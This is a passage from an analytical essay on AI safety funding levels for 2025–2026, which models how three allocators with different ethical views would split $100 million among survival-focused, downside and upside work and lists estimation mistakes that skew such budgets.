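The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some grants are counted twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The bulletin doesn't divide the money by kind of work, but one funder's plans give some indication. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses its safety grants on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, which is mostly downside work. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. If all of that went to downside work and nobody else funded any, everything else in AI safety would still get about 17 times as much. That ratio is near the bottom of MacAskill and Trammell's range of 10 to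 100.

Other funders support some of this work, so the true ratio could be lower. Longview Philanthropy has a fund for digital minds. Its 2026 call for proposals, described in *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, offered fellowships and project grants for work on topics such as AI introspection, legal frameworks and trade between AI agents. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, more researchers, developers and funders began to take the subject seriously that year. The bulletin mentions no comparable funder for deep space governance.

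Staff numbers are harder to find. One count for 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research, but didn't separate survival-focused work from the rest. Leaders who wrote memos for the February 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money. They also wanted more effort on human takeover and better futures, which is some evidence that people close to the work consider both neglected.

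AI safety may soon receive much more money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only a small part would go to safety, but 2% would be $800 million, nearly half the field's 2026 total. Anthropic has since listed (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

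Chen also asks how badly a crash would hurt safety funding, given that many safety funders hold their wealth in AI companies. This matters most for work that takes years to produce results. If AI progress stalls, that work gains the time it needs, but the shares that were going to fund it lose much of their value. A funder who wants to support it should therefore keep some money in assets that would hold their value if AI shares fell.

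### Three budgets

Suppose three allocators each have $100 million, believe the probabilities in the running example, and differ only in how they judge outcomes. The first maximises expected value with *w* = 1. The second is moderately risk-averse, with *k* = 2. The third has a downside-focused view, with *w* = 10. On that view, survival-focused work scores −0.016, downside work +0.082 and upside work +0.030.

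Suppose also that other people already spend $1.6 billion on survival-focused work and $80 million on each of the other two kinds. The total matches the bulletin's, but the split is invented. Finally, each doubling of spending on survival-focused work achieves 10% of the change in the table, and each doubling on the others achieves 0.5%. With logarithmic returns, the gain from the next dollar is proportional to

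full gain in the table × share achieved per doubling / total already spent

For the expected-value maximiser, with spending in millions of dollars and results in millionths, this is 0.020 × 10% / 1,600 = 1.25 for survival-focused work, 0.030 × 0.5% / 80 = 1.88 for upside work, and 0.63 for downside work. The first $40 million therefore goes to upside work, raising total upside spending from $80 million to $120 million and lowering its figure to 1.25, level with survival-focused work. Most of the rest goes to survival-focused work, because another million hardly changes the total spent there. The budget ends up at $56 million for survival and $44 million for upside work.

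The next table gives all three budgets, in millions of dollars, and varies the 0.5%.

| Share of the change achieved per doubling of downside or upside spending | Expected value (*w* = 1) | Risk-averse (*k* = 2) | Downside-focused (*w* = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 100 upside | 100 downside | 100 downside |
| 0.5% | 56 survival, 44 upside | 33 survival, 67 downside | 100 downside |
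| 0.1% | 100 survival | 100 survival | 100 downside |

(For the risk-averse allocator, the sum treats a tenth of a change as bringing a tenth of its gain, which is only approximately true.)

Tractability affects the first two budgets more than ethics does. When the tractability assumption changes from 1% to 0.1%, the expected-value maximiser and the risk-averse allocator both go from giving survival-focused work nothing to giving it everything. Only the downside-focused budget stays the same, because that allocator scores survival-focused work below zero however tractable it is.

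These figures are much more pessimistic about upside work than MacAskill and Trammell are. If flourishing is 20 times less tractable than survival in their sense, doubling spending closes 0.5% of the 90-point gap in *F*. That is 12% of the upside change in the table, not 0.5% of it. At 12%, the expected-value maximiser puts all $100 million into upside work, and it gives survival-focused work a share only if the figure is below about 0.75%. Someone who has the maximiser's values but favours survival-focused work must therefore either strongly hold doubts like Davidmanheim's or believe that *S* is much lower than 80%.

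Smaller corrections also matter when the figure is 0.5%. If lateness cuts the value of downside and upside work by a third, the expected-value maximiser reduces its upside grants from $44 million to about $5 million. But if survival-focused work rescues only below-average futures and gains 0.0038 instead of 0.020, the whole budget goes to upside work.

A researcher usually has to choose one job instead of splitting the week 56 to 44. MacAskill and Trammell think personal fit will often settle that choice, and the numbers support this view. By expected value, the first dollar of upside work does 1.5 times as much good as the first dollar of survival-focused work, but someone could easily be twice as good at one job as at the other.

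### Where they agree, and where they can trade

In the middle row, no kind of work appears in all three budgets. The three allocators disagree less than this suggests, because they all assign positive value to both downside and upside work and would welcome more of either from others.

Funders also respond to one another. If the downside-focused allocator gives first, total spending on downside work rises from $80 million to $180 million. The risk-averse allocator should then move its whole $100 million to survival-focused work, where it would do more good. Funders who hide their plans can crowd into the same small field, or each wait for someone else to fund it.

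Trade helps most when a change matters little to one side and a lot to the other. Suppose the expected-value maximiser spends the $56 million on alignment research. The downside-focused allocator asks for safeguards against near misses and coups, and in return moves $5 million from downside to upside work. The safeguards reduce what the research achieves by 5%, but the expected-value maximiser gains slightly more than that from the extra upside work. The downside-focused allocator also benefits if the deal removes just over a tenth of the harm they see in the other's survival grants. Real safeguards might easily do that, since the harm comes entirely from the minority of rescued futures that turn out badly.

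The best trades between the two sides are over how to carry out a project that one side is going to fund anyway. Exchanging cash would achieve much less, because a dollar moved from upside to downside work helps one side and hurts the other about as much.

### Mistakes that change the answer

Several mistakes are easy to make in this exercise, and some of them push consistently in one direction.

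- **Counting one project under two heads.** In the 2025 debate, Maxime Riché noted that some people say the same projects prevent extinction and improve the future, while others say the two kinds of project differ vastly in tractability. Riché argued that one of these groups must be wrong. An alignment project that moves ten points from AI takeover to shared power gains 0.015 in the running example. Entering that gain under survival and again under quality doubles it, which favours the project. Counting its funding twice does the opposite, because both fields then look less neglected. For grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* handles the overlap by averaging two totals for each cause: one that counts only organisations working mainly in that area, and one that also counts the full amount given to organisations with a second area.

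- **Reading a share of experts as a probability.** Of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed, 20% expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall. Someone who mistook this for a 20% chance of the bad future would double its share in the running example. Survival-focused work would then gain 0.015 instead of 0.020, and halving the bad share would gain 0.020 instead of 0.010. Here the mistake favours downside work, but with another survey it could go the other way.

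- **Letting an invented extreme decide.** Give a future worth −99 one chance in a thousand, taken from the mediocre future, and *F* falls from 0.10 to about 0.001. Taking the same chance for a future worth +1 raises *F* by less than 0.001. The scale has a top and no bottom, so made-up extremes nearly always favour downside work. A sensible precaution is to work out the budget with and without the extreme case.

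- **Counting one worry twice.** Some people really do think both that suffering counts for more and that gambles deserve caution. Others have a single strong feeling about terrible futures and express it once as *w* = 3 and again as *k* = 2. Either setting alone leaves removing near-zero risk with a gain of at least 0.010. Together they turn it into a loss of about 0.005, while the gain from downside work rises to 0.048. One way to check is to imagine that the bad future is certain. Whatever extra weight suffering still seems to deserve belongs in *w*, because risk aversion has no effect on a certain outcome.

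- **Treating survival-focused work as all alike.** With *w* = 10, each percentage point of near-zero risk removed loses 0.0008 if the rescued futures are average ones. Each point moved from AI takeover to shared power gains 0.0027. Lumping the two together makes a downside-focused funder too hostile to alignment research, and makes everyone too generous to projects that only rescue badly run worlds. Funding varies as well. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that groups campaigning to slow AI down are badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field and need money within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, so a funder should check the claim, but a total of $1.6 billion for survival-focused work wouldn't show whether it was true.
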